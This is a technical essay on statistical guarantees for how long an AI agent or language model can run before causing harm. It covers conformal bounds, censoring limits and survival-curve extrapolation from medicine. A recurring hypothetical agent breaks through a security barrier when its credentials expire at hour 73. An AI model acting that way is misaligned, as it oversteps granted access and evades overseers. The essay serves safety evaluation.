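The theorem holds for any language model, any distribution of prompts and any prediction model, however poor. Responses to the same prompt may depend on one another in any way, but the prompts must be independent draws from one population. The square-root term weakens the guarantee because the sample and budget are limited. The table shows the coverage that the formula guarantees with 95% confidence when the target is 90%.

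| Calibration prompts | Largest weight 1 | Largest weight 2 | Largest weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75.5% | 70.3% | 11.6% |
| 19,888 | 86.8% | 85.6% | 72.4% |
| 100,000 | 88.6% | 88.0% | 82.2% |

A largest weight of 1 means that the tester can test every prompt in full. Even then, reducing the loss to one percentage point takes about 210,000 prompts. These figures are worst cases, and the method did much better in experiments. But a developer who needs a guarantee for a rare and serious harm can't rely on typical performance. The formula is of little use for a coverage such as 99.9% at realistic sample sizes.

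The method cannot give any prompt a bound above the cap M. Since γ = nM/B, M equals the largest weight, γ, times the average budget per prompt. With a largest weight of 2 and an average budget of 600 responses per prompt, the highest possible bound is 1,200. If a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe response, its true bound is about 105,000, so the method's bound is correct but almost 90 times too low. If all 19,888 prompts were that safe, reaching the true bound with the same largest weight would take about a billion responses.

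### The test on 99,442 prompts

Davidov and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. Of 100,000 simulated prompts, 90% had a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of an unsafe response on each try, and the rest had a chance of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. Bounds taken directly from the prediction model missed the 90% target. The simple plan with random limits fell far below the target on small budgets and exceeded it on large ones. The optimized plan stayed close to the target at every budget, and its bounds approached those an unlimited budget would give.

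The real data came from RealToxicityPrompts, an existing collection of 99,442 sentences compiled to measure toxic language. The first half of each sentence served as the prompt, and Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, completed it. An automatic classifier called Detoxify gave each completion a toxicity score, and any score above 0.5 counted as unsafe. The experiment used about 30 million responses. Roughly 25 million were used to train the prediction model, with 500 responses for each of about 49,700 prompts. The budget B covers only the calibration step, so it excludes most of the responses.

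On these data, bounds from the prediction model alone were lower than necessary. The simple plan gave invalid and unstable bounds at small budgets. The optimized plan came close to 90% coverage at every budget, and its bounds rose as the budget grew. The researchers repeated the calibration only five times and divided the prompts the same way each time, so the results don't show how much a different division would change them.

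The cap also made the result easy to check. No bound from the optimized plan reached 2,400, so the researchers could generate as many responses as the bound specified for every test prompt and count how often an unsafe one appeared before the bound. Some bounds from the other methods were so high that the researchers could only calculate a range for the coverage.

### Average coverage and individual cases

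The 90% coverage holds on average across prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn that users can't expect 90% coverage among prompts picked for their especially high bounds. But a developer might want to make such a selection, for example by releasing an agent only for the tasks with the highest bounds. Any tasks whose safety the prediction model overestimates will be overrepresented in that selection.

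A guarantee for each individual case would solve this, but Candès and colleagues prove that no method can give a useful one without assuming a distribution. Their Theorem 5 considers any method whose 90% bound holds for every possible description X, whatever the distribution of T. For almost any description that is not common enough to recur in the data, the method must return a bound of zero at least 90% of the time, even if the analyst knows the censoring mechanism perfectly. Suppose a method often returned a bound of 50 hours for some unusual task, but that task belonged to a tiny group of similar tasks that always cause harm at hour 40. If the group is small enough, a typical sample contains none of its members, so the data look the same as they would without the group. The method therefore still returns 50 hours, which is wrong for the whole group.

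Guarantees for groups are possible if the analyst defines the groups in advance. Evaluators could calibrate separately for coding tasks and web tasks and get 90% coverage in each, but each group needs enough runs of its own. Sesia and Svetnik's survival bands can be used to select patients by their predicted survival. A user chooses a time and a probability, such as three years and 80%, and the method flags patients whose estimated chance of surviving that long is high enough after correcting for the model's errors. With enough data and an accurate model of the censoring, on average at least 80% of the flagged patients will survive for three years. An evaluator could similarly flag tasks on which an agent is likely to run for 72 hours without causing harm.

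### Labels, prompts and hours

Davidov and colleagues treat Detoxify's judgments as the truth because people could not have labelled millions of responses. If the classifier wrongly flags safe responses, the bounds are just lower than they need to be. Missing unsafe responses is worse because it can make the bounds too high. Suppose the classifier misses half of the unsafe responses at random, and a prompt's 90% bound is exactly right according to the classifier. Unsafe responses are then twice as frequent as the labels suggest, so the true coverage is only about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. An automatic judge may well miss more than half of the unsafe responses when the harm is subtler than toxic language, as with faulty code.

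The guarantee also assumes that future prompts come from the same population as the calibration prompts. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail even in ordinary use, as users change what they ask, and they are working on ways to recalibrate the bounds over time. The RealToxicityPrompts test could not reveal this failure because the researchers drew the calibration and test prompts from the same fixed collection.

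The main limitation for delayed harm is that T counts responses rather than time. The bound is the same whether a thousand responses take a minute on a fast server or a month of ordinary use. The classifier also labels each response as soon as the model has written it, so the study includes nothing like an action that causes harm days later. Calibrating with 600 responses per prompt took about an hour on six graphics processors, but there is no similar shortcut for a harm that takes 30 days to appear.

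Testing a few cases in full also works when time is measured in hours. With the same 72,000 hours, evaluators could choose 100 of the 1,000 tasks at random and run the agent on each for 720 hours. If no harm occurred, the 90% lower bound would be 720 hours, and the 95% upper limit on the chance of harm within 30 days would be 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. That limit is about ten times as high as the one for 72 hours, but it covers the planned deployment without assuming a distribution for T. Even with all the runs in parallel, the test would take 30 days, which is longer than outside testers have access before a release.

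## Why does every distribution-free bound stop at the longest follow-up?

Suppose one agent in the 1,000-run test never causes harm, while another would cause harm at hour 73 of every run, when its login credentials expire and it breaks through a security barrier to get back in. Every run stops at hour 72, so both agents produce 1,000 clean runs, and repeating the test would not tell them apart. A statistical method that uses only these records gives both agents the same lower bound. If the method is valid for both, it can't return a bound of 720 hours, even though that would be correct for the harmless agent, because it would be wrong in every run of the other.

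The same reasoning limits every distribution-free bound, upper or lower. It applies even when the evaluators know the censoring mechanism exactly, as they do here. Theorem 1 of Candès and colleagues covers the case where the mechanism is unknown.

### The proof for upper bounds

Let T be the time to harm, τ the longest follow-up, and s the probability that T is later than τ. If s is greater than α, and a method returns an upper bound U with coverage of at least 1 − α for every distribution of T, then U must be infinite with probability at least 1 − α/s.

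1. Leave the distribution of T unchanged up to τ, and move all the probability beyond τ to a single late time M, such as a million hours.
2. Nobody watches a run past τ, so the test produces the same records with the same probabilities as before. The method calculates U from the record, so the distribution of U is also unchanged.
3. Under the new distribution, a new case causes harm at time M with probability s, and U misses that harm whenever U is less than M. The new case is independent of the record, so this happens with probability s × P(U < M).
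4. The method must also be valid for the new distribution, so s × P(U < M) is at most α, and P(U < M) is at most α/s.
5. This is true however late M is, so the probability that U is finite is at most α/s.

In the 1,000-run test, the 95% limit on the chance of harm within 72 hours was 0.30%. If the true chance were that high, s would be 0.997. With α = 0.1, the upper bound would then have to be infinite at least 89.9% of the time.

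This derivation confirms Holmes and Marandon's statement about a fixed censoring time. It also shows that finite bounds are still possible in two situations, neither of which helps the developer. First, a method could ignore the data and return infinity 90% of the time and zero otherwise. It would have 90% coverage for every distribution, but its finite answers would be worthless. Second, a finite bound is possible if s is below α, but then more than 90% of runs cause harm before the test ends, and nobody would deploy such an agent.

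A "probably approximately correct" guarantee rules out most of these random answers. Suppose the evaluators want 95% confidence that the bound from their one test has 90% coverage. Whenever U is finite, the distribution with a late enough M gives U at most 0.3% coverage. The method can therefore return a finite bound in at most 5% of tests.

The limit is the same if the developer asks only about harms that eventually occur, leaving out harmless actions because their upper bound is infinite anyway. In the new distribution, every run that outlasts the test causes harm at the finite time M, so the developer's question still covers all of these runs. The developer can't tell from 1,000 clean runs whether they were harmless or would have caused harm later. Telling the difference requires a further assumption, such as those behind models with an immune fraction.

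### The proof for lower bounds

For a lower bound L, we can move all the probability beyond τ to one minute after τ. The records again keep the same probabilities, but now every run causes harm by τ plus one minute. If L is later than that, it is wrong for every new case, so a valid method returns such a bound with probability at most α. The same argument works for any delay shorter than a minute, so L can exceed τ with probability at most α. The 72-hour lower bound from the clean test is therefore the highest a distribution-free method can give, apart from random answers.

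The same change to the distribution shows that the test can put only a lower limit on the 30-day risk. The chance of harm within 720 hours is at least the chance within 72 hours, but it could be 100%, as it is for the agent with the expiring credentials. A 95% upper confidence limit that is valid for every distribution must therefore be 100% in at least 95% of tests.

A distribution-free method makes no assumption about the hazard after hour 72, so it can't rule out every run failing at hour 73, even though few people would expect that. A developer may have good reasons to rule it out, for example because an engineer has checked when the credentials expire, but doing so means making an assumption about the hazard after hour 72.

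### More runs, better predictions and prior beliefs

With a million clean runs instead of a thousand, the 95% limit on the chance of harm within 72 hours would fall from 0.30% to 0.0003%. But the proof doesn't use the number of runs, so distribution-free bounds would still stop at τ. The restriction on upper bounds would even become slightly stricter, because s would be closer to 1.

A better prediction model doesn't extend the bound past the longest follow-up either. Conformal prediction can correct a poor model because the calibration runs show how far its predictions were from the actual times. Suppose a model predicts that each run will cause harm after 1,000 hours. A clean run of 72 hours shows only that the ratio of actual to predicted time is above 0.072. The lower bound for a new run is then 0.072 × 1,000 = 72 hours, and the upper bound is infinite. The 1,000-hour prediction may be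 right, but the developer would need reasons other than the calibration to trust it.

Someone who starts from prior beliefs faces the same difficulty. Suppose that before the test, a forecaster thinks the harmless agent is 99 times as likely as the agent that fails at hour 73. Either agent was certain to produce 1,000 clean runs, so the odds are still 99 to 1 after the test, even though the forecaster has learned a lot about the first 72 hours.

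### Descriptions of the task

A description of each task can help if the evaluators followed some similar cases for longer. Suppose they follow half of the coding runs for 720 hours and every web run for 72. Under the proof, the limit is then 720 hours for coding tasks but still 72 for web tasks. To apply the late coding results to web tasks, the evaluators would have to assume that hazards after hour 72 are similar for both, and they would have no web data from that period to check this.

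Because coverage is an average over all cases, a method could still give web tasks finite upper bounds. If web tasks make up 5% of cases, all those bounds could be wrong and coverage would still be 90%, as long as the bounds for coding tasks were right 95% of the time.

The description can also include what has happened so far. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Wang, Levis and colleagues, 2026) uses patients' medical history up to a chosen moment to predict survival times for those still alive then. For predictions at year five in two sets of patient data, its median prediction intervals were up to 60% shorter than those of methods that used only information from the start. An evaluator could use an agent's logs from the first 72 hours to predict what comes next, but only after following other runs with similar logs for more than 72 hours.

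### Finite upper bounds for some cases

Holmes and Marandon obtain finite upper bounds without assuming a distribution, but only for cases that resemble those in which the event was observed. Suppose evaluators test a riskier agent on varied tasks for 72 hours, and half of the runs cause harm. The method first trains a classifier to predict, from the task description, whether a run will cause harm during the test or be censored. For 90% coverage, a new task qualifies for a finite bound only if the classifier rates observed harm as more likely for it than for about 95% of the censored calibration runs.

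If the task passes, the method calculates a two-sided interval by ordinary conformal prediction, using only the calibration runs in which harm occurred. Otherwise it gives just a lower bound. The error rates add up as follows:

- At most 5% of censored cases pass by mistake.
- At most 5% of uncensored cases fall outside the two-sided interval.
- The lower bound is too high in at most 5% of all cases.

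Each case is either censored or uncensored, so the first two errors together affect at most 5% of all cases, and the total is at most 10%. The guarantee for a simple lower bound on min(T, C), the time when observation ends, doesn't depend on why it ended. It holds even if an operator stops runs that look dangerous, a practice that invalidates many other methods.

These upper bounds still provide no information about harm after τ. Any harm during the test occurs by hour 72, so the evaluators could cut off every two-sided interval there without losing any guaranteed coverage. If a run outlasts the test, the guarantee already counts any finite upper bound for it as an error. At most 5% of such runs receive one, which is within the proof's limit.

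The method also needs a reasonable number of observed events. In one of Holmes and Marandon's simulations, with 30% of cases censored, only about 12% of new cases received a finite upper bound. They recommend giving only a lower bound when censoring is heavy. In the 1,000-run test, all cases are censored, so the classifier has no example of harm to learn from and the method has no observed times to build an interval from.

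### Weights for unobserved events

Other methods can give every case a two-sided interval by weighting the observed events. *Doubly Robust and Efficient Calibration of Prediction Sets for Right-Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Farina, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Kuchibhotla, 2025) counts an event observed at time t as 1/P(C ≥ t) events, where C is the censoring time. Suppose evaluators randomly choose half of the runs to last 720 hours and stop the rest at hour 72. A harm observed at hour 300 then counts as two, because on average the shorter runs would have produced one more if they had continued.

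This works only if every event that can happen has some chance of being observed, a condition called positivity. A harm at hour 800 has no such chance, so its weight would be 1/0 and no observed harm can represent it. Wang and colleagues explain that positivity makes it possible to learn about the latest events, and they warn that their intervals may lose coverage without it. If every run stops at hour 72, positivity requires every run to cause harm by then, which the 1,000 clean runs contradict. A lower bound of up to 72 hours is still possible, because the cutoff method of Candès and colleagues needs a chance of follow-up only as far as its cutoff.

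A small chance of long follow-up satisfies the condition, but the guarantee may be weak. *Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (Mao, 2026) gives a formula for how far coverage can fall short of its target. The table applies it to a 90% target with 95% confidence, assuming evaluators know each case's chance of being followed to the end of the prediction period.

| Chance of follow-up to the end | Guaranteed coverage, 1,000 calibration cases | Guaranteed coverage, 100,000 calibration cases |
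|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 89% |
| 50% | 66% | 88% |
| 10% | None | 75% |

These are worst cases, and coverage in Mao's simulations was usually close to the target. As the chance of follow-up approaches zero, the number of cases needed for any guarantee grows without limit. Mao therefore predicts only what happens within a period that the follow-up covers, such as how many days of the next year a patient will spend alive and out of hospital. The equivalent for the 1,000-run test would be the number of harm-free hours in the first 72. That number can't exceed 72, and it gives the developer no information about harm in the other 648 hours.

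If positivity fails, two versions of the same weighting method can give opposite answers. Suppose an agent causes harm in 100 of 1,000 runs within 72 hours, and in 95 of these by hour 60. Each observed harm has a weight of 1, because the evaluators were prepared to watch every run for 72 hours. One version divides by the number of runs. The share of runs with harm is 9.5% by hour 60 and never reaches 90% during the test, so this version gives no finite upper bound.

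Farina and colleagues use a version that divides by the total weight of the observed events, because it is often more stable. This leaves out the runs without observed harm. Of the 100 harms, 95 came by hour 60, so 60 hours would be accepted as a 90% upper bound, even though 900 of the 1,000 runs were still free of harm at hour 72. The same mistake is safe for lower bounds, which are Farina and colleagues' main subject. The omitted runs all lasted longer than those with observed harm, so leaving them out makes the lower bound too low.

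### The longest time observed and the longest time possible

The longest time in a test record can be shorter than the longest follow-up the design allowed. Suppose no recorded time exceeds 40 hours. If the sandbox always shuts down at hour 40, then τ is 40 hours and the evaluators know nothing about later harm. But if all 1,000 runs caused harm by hour 40 and the evaluators would have kept watching until hour 72, the record is strong evidence that few runs would stay free of harm beyond hour 40. Readers can't distinguish these cases unless the evaluators publish each run's planned limit as well as its end time.

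A design can also allow long runs but make them very rare. Suppose each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a 720-hour limit and otherwise stops at hour 72. By design, τ is 720 hours, so the proof no longer rules out a bound that extends to hour 720. But 37% of tests with 1,000 runs would include no long run. If a test included only one and it caused no harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of harm within 720 hours would be 95%. Evaluators need many long runs to learn much about late harm.

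### Extrapolation without a warning

The limit is worth proving, even though it may seem obvious that nobody can observe what happens after they stop watching. A program can easily return a finite number for a time beyond τ with no warning that the number rests on an assumption. The Kaplan–Meier curve for the 1,000 clean runs is 1 until hour 72 and then stops. At hour 720, a program that carries the last value forward would return 100% survival, and one that sets the curve to zero after the last observation would return 0%, though the data don't favor either value.

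Holmes and Marandon tested their method on patient data with several survival models. The Cox model, a standard regression model, doesn't extend past the last observed time, so the upper bound becomes infinite if the interval reaches that far. The Weibull model uses a formula that defines the survival curve for all times. With this model, they write, the method "extrapolates in many instances", and their plots show finite upper bounds later than any time in the data. The overall coverage guarantee is the same for both models, but it doesn't support the part of a bound beyond the last observation.

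*Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis* (Qin, Piao and colleagues, 2024) also uses a regression model, together with repeated samples from the data, to calculate its two-sided intervals. In the paper's simulations, the intervals had good coverage even when the model was wrong, particularly under moderate censoring. But simulations test only the distributions that the researchers chose, and resampling the 1,000-run record would never produce a harm after hour 72.

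Even a safeguard against dividing by zero can create a finite bound. *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift* (Shin, Lee and Kang, 2025) studies a method by Yi and colleagues that calculates a p-value for each candidate time and keeps the times whose p-value is above α. For a time far later than any observed harm, the p-value is w/(W + w), where w is the weight of that time and W is the total weight of the observed harms.

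In the test with 100 observed harms, W is 100. After hour 72 the chance of censoring is 1, so w is 1/(1 − 1), which is infinite. The p-value is then 1, and the method correctly keeps all late times. Computers can't work with an infinite weight, so Shin and colleagues cap the estimated chance of censoring below 1. With a cap of 0.99, w is 100 and the p-value is 0.5, so the method still keeps the late times. With a cap of 0.9, w is only 10 and the p-value is 0.09. If α = 0.1, the method then excludes the late times and returns a finite upper bound, although 90% of the runs outlasted the test. With 1,000 observed harms, the same would happen at a cap of 0.99.

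Shin and colleagues report that under heavy censoring, upper bounds can depend strongly on such cutoffs and on which candidate times the analyst includes. They suggest checking that the p-value rises to a single peak over time and then falls. If it rises again at late times, they recommend giving only a lower bound.

Developers can also recalculate a bound from the same data with a different cap, a later last candidate time or another type of survival curve. If this changes an upper bound beyond τ, the data did not determine that bound. For example, a constant hazard that matches the 100 harms in 1,000 runs implies that 90% of runs will have caused harm by about hour 1,570. A curve whose hazard falls to zero at hour 72 can match the same 100 harms but implies that the other 900 runs will never cause harm.

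## How much does the answer depend on the failure curve that is assumed?

To make any claim about hours 72 to 720, the developer has to assume how the hazard continues after the test. The usual method is to choose a parametric curve (a formula for the hazard with one or two adjustable numbers), fit it to the test record, and use it to calculate the later risk. For the 1,000 clean runs, the 95% limit on the chance of harm within 30 days can be below 1% or as high as 95%, depending on the curve.

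### Four common curves

*NICE DSU Technical Support Document 14* (Latimer, 2011) describes the curves that health economists use most often to model patients' survival. Latimer wrote it for the Decision Support Unit of NICE, the British body that judges whether treatments are worth their cost. Four of the curves show how differently the hazard can behave after observation ends.

Under an exponential curve, the hazard is constant, so a run that has lasted 72 hours without harm is as likely to cause harm in its next hour as a run that has just started.

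Under a Weibull curve, the hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), where k is the shape parameter. If k is 1, the curve is exponential. If k is 2, the hazard at hour 720 is ten times the hazard at hour 72. The hazard can rise or fall over time, but it can't switch from one to the other.

Under a Gompertz curve, the hazard grows or shrinks by the same percentage every hour. A growing Gompertz hazard eventually overtakes any Weibull hazard. If the Gompertz hazard shrinks, the cumulative hazard approaches a finite limit, so some runs never cause harm.

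Under a log-normal curve, the logarithm of the time to harm follows a bell curve. The hazard rises and then falls, and a few runs typically go a very long time before harm occurs. This curve suits a harm that needs time to develop and becomes less likely once a run has passed the most dangerous period.

### The 30-day risk after 1,000 clean runs

The 95% limit on the chance of harm within 72 hours was 0.30%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard H(72) of at most 0.0030. Under a Weibull curve, H(t) is proportional to t^k. A 30-day (720-hour) deployment is ten times as long as the test, so H(720) = H(72) × 10^k, and the chance of harm during the deployment is 1 − exp(−H(720)). If k = 2, H(720) is at most 0.0030 × 100 = 0.30, and the chance of harm is at most 26%.

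| Shape parameter k | Hazard at hour 720 compared with hour 72 | 95% limit on harm within 30 days | Clean 72-hour runs needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About a third | 0.9% | 940 |
| 1 | The same | 2.95% | 3,000 |
| 2 | 10 times | 26% | 30,000 |
| 3 | 100 times | 95% | 300,000 |

With k = 1, the limit is the same as for 100 clean runs of 720 hours, because only the total hours matter when the hazard is constant. A developer who counts 72,000 test hours as 100 clean deployments is therefore assuming a constant hazard.

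The other curves give a similar range of limits. With a Gompertz curve, the limit is 0.6% if the hazard halves every 72 hours and 95% if it doubles every 72 hours, even though the hazard would only have doubled between the start and the end of a test run. With a log-normal curve, the limit is 5.5% if the logarithm of the time to harm, T, has a standard deviation of 2, and 33% if the standard deviation is 1. In the second case, the hazard would keep rising until about hour 700.

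### Why the test record doesn't determine k

The chance that all 1,000 runs stay free of harm is exp(−1,000 × H(72)), so H(72) is the only feature of the curve that affects it. If H(72) is 0.001, that chance is 37% whether k is 0.5 or 3. Seeing no harm in the 1,000 runs is therefore no evidence for one value of k over another.

Assuming a Weibull curve but letting k take any value does not help either, because the limit on the 30-day risk is still 100%, as it is without a curve. For example, with k = 500 and H(72) at its limit, 95% of runs would cause harm by hour 73, which is close to the behaviour of the agent whose login credentials expire.

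A statistical program may still select a curve. Analysts often choose the curve with the lowest Akaike's information criterion (AIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with every adjustable number. Both the exponential and the Weibull curve fit a clean record almost perfectly if the hazard is close to zero, so their scores differ only in the penalty for adjustable numbers, which is 2 for the exponential and 4 for the Weibull. An evaluator who therefore chose the exponential curve would report a limit of 2.95% without any evidence that the hazard is constant.

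Observing a few harms does little to narrow the estimate of 30-day risk. Suppose three of the 1,000 runs cause harm, at hours 20, 45 and 65. When harm is rare, the best estimate of k is the number of harms divided by the sum of ln(72/t) over the times t of those harms. Here the estimate is 3/1.85 = 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 3.9. Even if H(72) were known to be exactly 0.003, the 30-day risk could be from 0.6% to almost 100% across that interval.

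With 30 harms and an estimate of k = 1, the interval for k would run from 0.67 to 1.39, and the 30-day risk would range from about 13% to 52%. But few developers would consider releasing an agent that causes harm in 3% of three-day runs. The safer an agent is during the test, the fewer harms there are to estimate k from.

### Good fit during the test

These intervals also assume that the Weibull formula still holds after hour 72. One way to check a formula against the observed period is to plot the logarithm of the cumulative hazard against the logarithm of time, which gives a straight line with slope k if the curve is Weibull. The 1,000 clean runs provide no points for this plot. Even with many harms, a line that stays straight until hour 72 could bend afterwards. Latimer warns that such plots, and scores like the AIC, measure only the fit to the observed data and don't show whether a curve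 suits the time after follow-up.

The curve that best fits the observed data can still predict later survival poorly. In *Evaluation of survival extrapolation in immuno-oncology using multiple pre-planned data cuts*, Bullement, Willis and colleagues (2020) fitted curves to data from a trial of the cancer drug avelumab. The trial's 88 patients had Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare skin cancer, and each had at least 12 months of follow-up. The log-normal curve had the best AIC, but it predicted that about 22% of patients would be alive at 36 months, and 32% were.

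One of the alternatives was a spline, a flexible curve made of pieces that join smoothly. Its AIC was only 1.6 points worse, which is too small a difference to reject a curve by a common rule of thumb. Its prediction of 25.5% was closer, though still too low. When the researchers refitted the curves to the 36-month data, the log-normal no longer had the best score.

### Averaging over curves

An analyst who can't decide between curves can average their predictions, giving each curve a weight. The weights normally depend on how well each curve fits, but every k in the table fits the clean record equally well, so the average is determined by the weights the analyst chose at the start.

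Suppose two forecasters both set H(72) at its limit of 0.0030. The first gives weights of 30%, 60%, 9% and 1% to k = 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, and gets an average 30-day risk of 5%. The second weights the four values equally and gets 31%. More than 60% of the first forecaster's risk comes from k = 2 and k = 3, which together have a weight of only 10%, so a small change in the weights of these unlikely curves would change the answer considerably.

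A third forecaster might start from the late risk, convinced that H(720) is 1 (a 63% chance of harm within 30 days) but unsure about k. If k = 3, H(72) is 0.001 and the chance of a clean test is 37%. If k = 1, H(72) is 0.1 and the chance is practically zero. After the clean test, this forecaster is almost certain that the hazard rises steeply. The first two forecasters learned nothing about k from the same record because they had assumed a different link between the early and late hazard.

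### The case for stated priors

Bayesian statisticians express such beliefs as prior probabilities and update them with data. They can reply that choosing a single curve is also a prior, with all the weight on one formula. If the developer states the weights, a critic can dispute the 1% on k = 3 and recalculate the result. A prior can also include outside data, such as estimates of k from AI agents' failures on ordinary tasks, if the developer can justify applying them to harm. Developers can avoid choosing a particular curve by making a weaker assumption, for example that the hazard never rises.

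*survextrap* (2023) describes a software package for this kind of analysis. The package models the hazard as a spline and calculates a range of possible hazards after the data end, assuming only that the hazard changes smoothly. According to the paper, the results can be sensitive to modelling choices when data are weak. Smoothness is plausible for many diseases, but the hazard of the agent with the expiring credentials jumps at hour 73.

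Users of the package can add outside data on later survival, such as patient registries or the death rates of the general population. *A simulation and case study to evaluate the extrapolation performance* (2025) concludes that this approach can extrapolate accurately when it makes the most of trial and real-world data, but warns that outside data may come from a different population or be biased. An AI developer could similarly use months of logs from an earlier model, but would have to assume that the new model's late hazard is related to the old one's. The developer could test that assumption only for the period in which it had observed both models.

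Where suitable data are lacking, analysts can ask experts. *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 26* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance on obtaining and reporting experts' knowledge and uncertainty about long-term survival. In a study of melanoma, a skin cancer, Paly, Kurt and colleagues (2022, *Heterogeneity in Survival with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors*) asked two clinicians for their best estimates of survival at 10 and 20 years, with upper and lower limits. Almost all the fitted curves gave predictions within these limits. The clinicians' judgement helped to exclude the most pessimistic curves, but it couldn't settle the choice among the others.

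Clinicians can draw on patients they have treated over many years, but nobody has comparable experience with a newly trained AI model. Developers would have to rely more on engineering knowledge, such as when the agent's credentials expire.

### How NICE handles extrapolation

Medicine has a long record of extrapolation because health systems often have to decide on a drug before a trial shows how long patients taking it live. NICE compares treatments over a patient's lifetime, so it must account for survival after the trial ends. In *Prevalence of Immature Survival Data for Anti-Cancer Drugs*, Gibbons and Latimer (2024) report that 41% of NICE's decisions in appraisals of single cancer treatments between 2015 and 2017 relied on survival data with limited follow-up.

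Latimer recommends that analysts fit a range of curves and compare them with the observed data, using plots and scores such as the AIC. He then wants them to justify the part of the curve after follow-up with outside data, biological plausibility or clinical opinion. He considers the second check more important when much of the curve is extrapolation, and a curve that passes only one check likely to be inappropriate. His review of past NICE appraisals of advanced cancer treatments found that in the vast majority, the curves had not been chosen systematically. His guide is advice from the Decision Support Unit, not formal NICE policy.

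Rutherford, Lambert and colleagues (2020), in *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 21. Flexible Methods for Survival Analysis*, extend the guidance to hazards that rise and fall in more complicated ways. They advise analysts to consider how the hazard is likely to behave before choosing a method, rather than treat the flexible methods as more curves to try on the data. They also recommend including the death rates of the general population, so that a model does not predict, for example, that 90-year-old cancer survivors have a lower risk of death than other people their age.

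The mixture-cure model, one of the flexible methods, divides patients into a fraction π that the disease will never kill and a remainder that it eventually would. Leaving aside deaths from other causes, the overall survival function is S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S₁(t), where S₁ is the survival function of the second group. The curve falls at first and then flattens at π. The 1,000 clean AI runs can't determine π, since π = 1 and π = 0 can fit them equally well.

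Even when a trial compares two treatments, analysts must assume how the difference between them continues after follow-up ends. *Flexible Survival Extrapolation with Blended Hazards* (Zhu, Hemstock and colleagues, 2026) says that conventional methods assume the long-term effect follows the pattern in the trial. Experience with drugs that patients stop taking at a fixed time has challenged this assumption, because the effect of these drugs may gradually fade.

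### Early predictions and later survival

Cancer immunotherapy, which uses the patient's immune system against the tumour, has been a demanding test of these methods. Some patients respond and live for years, while others die soon. The hazard therefore tends to rise at first and then fall as responders make up more of the survivors. Early data may show little sign of the later fall.

The table draws on the avelumab study and two others, all of which fitted curves to early trial data and compared the predictions with later follow-up. *Survival extrapolation in cancer immunotherapy* (Bullement, Latimer and Bell Gorrod, 2019) examined a melanoma trial of the drug ipilimumab with 502 patients, about half of whom received ipilimumab with chemotherapy. *Predicting Survival for Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-Cell Therapy* (Vadgama, Mann and colleagues, 2022) examined a lymphoma trial in which 101 patients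 received their own genetically modified immune cells.

| Treatment | Early follow-up | Time of check | Curve | Predicted survival | Observed survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipilimumab with chemotherapy | 3 years | 5 years | Piecewise curve from the NICE appraisal | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| | | | Weibull with an immune fraction | 17.4% | |
| | | | Log-normal with an immune fraction | 14.4% | |
| | | | Other fitted curves | 10.1% to 13.2% | |
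| Modified immune cells | 12 months | 48 months | Weibull | About 10% | 43.6% |
| | | | Weibull with an immune fraction | About 49% | |
| | | | Gompertz with an immune fraction | About 52% | |
| Avelumab | 12 months | 36 months | Log-normal | About 22% | 32.1% |
| | | | Spline | 25.5% | |

The largest error in the table is for the lymphoma patients, where the ordinary Weibull curve underestimated survival by 33.5 percentage points, more than three-quarters of the observed survival. All the standard curves and splines underestimated survival at 48 months. Curves with an immune fraction did better, but some of them had low immune fractions when fitted to the 12-month data, and these were the least accurate of this group. Estimates of the immune fraction stabilized only with later data.

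Paly and colleagues found similar results in a larger melanoma trial, CheckMate 067, with 945 patients in three treatment groups. They selected the best curve of each of six types, and all six fitted the 28-month data closely. But for patients who received two immunotherapy drugs, the predicted average survival over the next 20 years ranged from 4.6 to 7.0 years (with later years counting for less). With 60 months of data, the range narrowed to 5.8–6.8 years, and the best-fitting standard curve changed from a log-normal to a Gompertz.

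A model can also predict one outcome of a treatment well and another poorly. *What did time reveal*, a conference abstract on the cancer drug larotrectinib, compares predictions from a 2018 Weibull model with data from 2024. The model predicted that 48% of patients would be alive at eight years, and 53% were. It also predicted that 15% would be alive without cancer progression at six years, but the observed figure was 30%.

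Extrapolation has been more accurate over shorter periods. *A review and validation of overall survival extrapolation in health technology assessments* (2018) compared manufacturers' survival predictions from ten NICE appraisals of immunotherapy drugs with later data, on average nine months after the original data ended. The predictions were too low by an average of 1.9 percentage points, and individual errors ranged from 9.2 points too low to 4.6 points too high.

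### What made some predictions succeed

Bullement and colleagues conclude that the accurate curves for ipilimumab succeeded because they included outside information. The curves with an immune fraction used general death rates, and the NICE curve used a cancer registry. But the NICE curve used the registry only after year five. Its prediction for year five used only trial data, with observed survival until year two and then a log-normal curve fitted to the patients who survived past that point. Its success at year five is therefore weak evidence for the value of registry data. Fitting the later patients separately kept the many early deaths from distorting the estimate of the later hazard.

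The CheckMate results also suggest that differences between patients are the main reason. Three types of curve gave accurate predictions at 60 months: curves with an immune fraction, curves with two hidden groups of patients, and separate curves for patients whose tumours had or had not responded by month six. Curves with two hidden groups don't need an immune fraction or outside data. All three allow the surviving population to change as the patients at greatest risk die, which doctors expected from how the drugs work.

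Outside data helped distinguish between the curves in the longer term. For ipilimumab alone, Paly and colleagues used records of 1,861 patients from 12 other studies to set a plausible range of 16.5% to 23.8% for ten-year survival. Among the curves fitted to the 28-month data, only those with an immune fraction or two hidden groups agreed with the outside data at both seven and ten years. Medicom's *Long term benefit of nivolumab ipilimumab and pembrolizumab* reports that ten-year survival with ipilimumab alone in CheckMate 067 was 19%, within that range.

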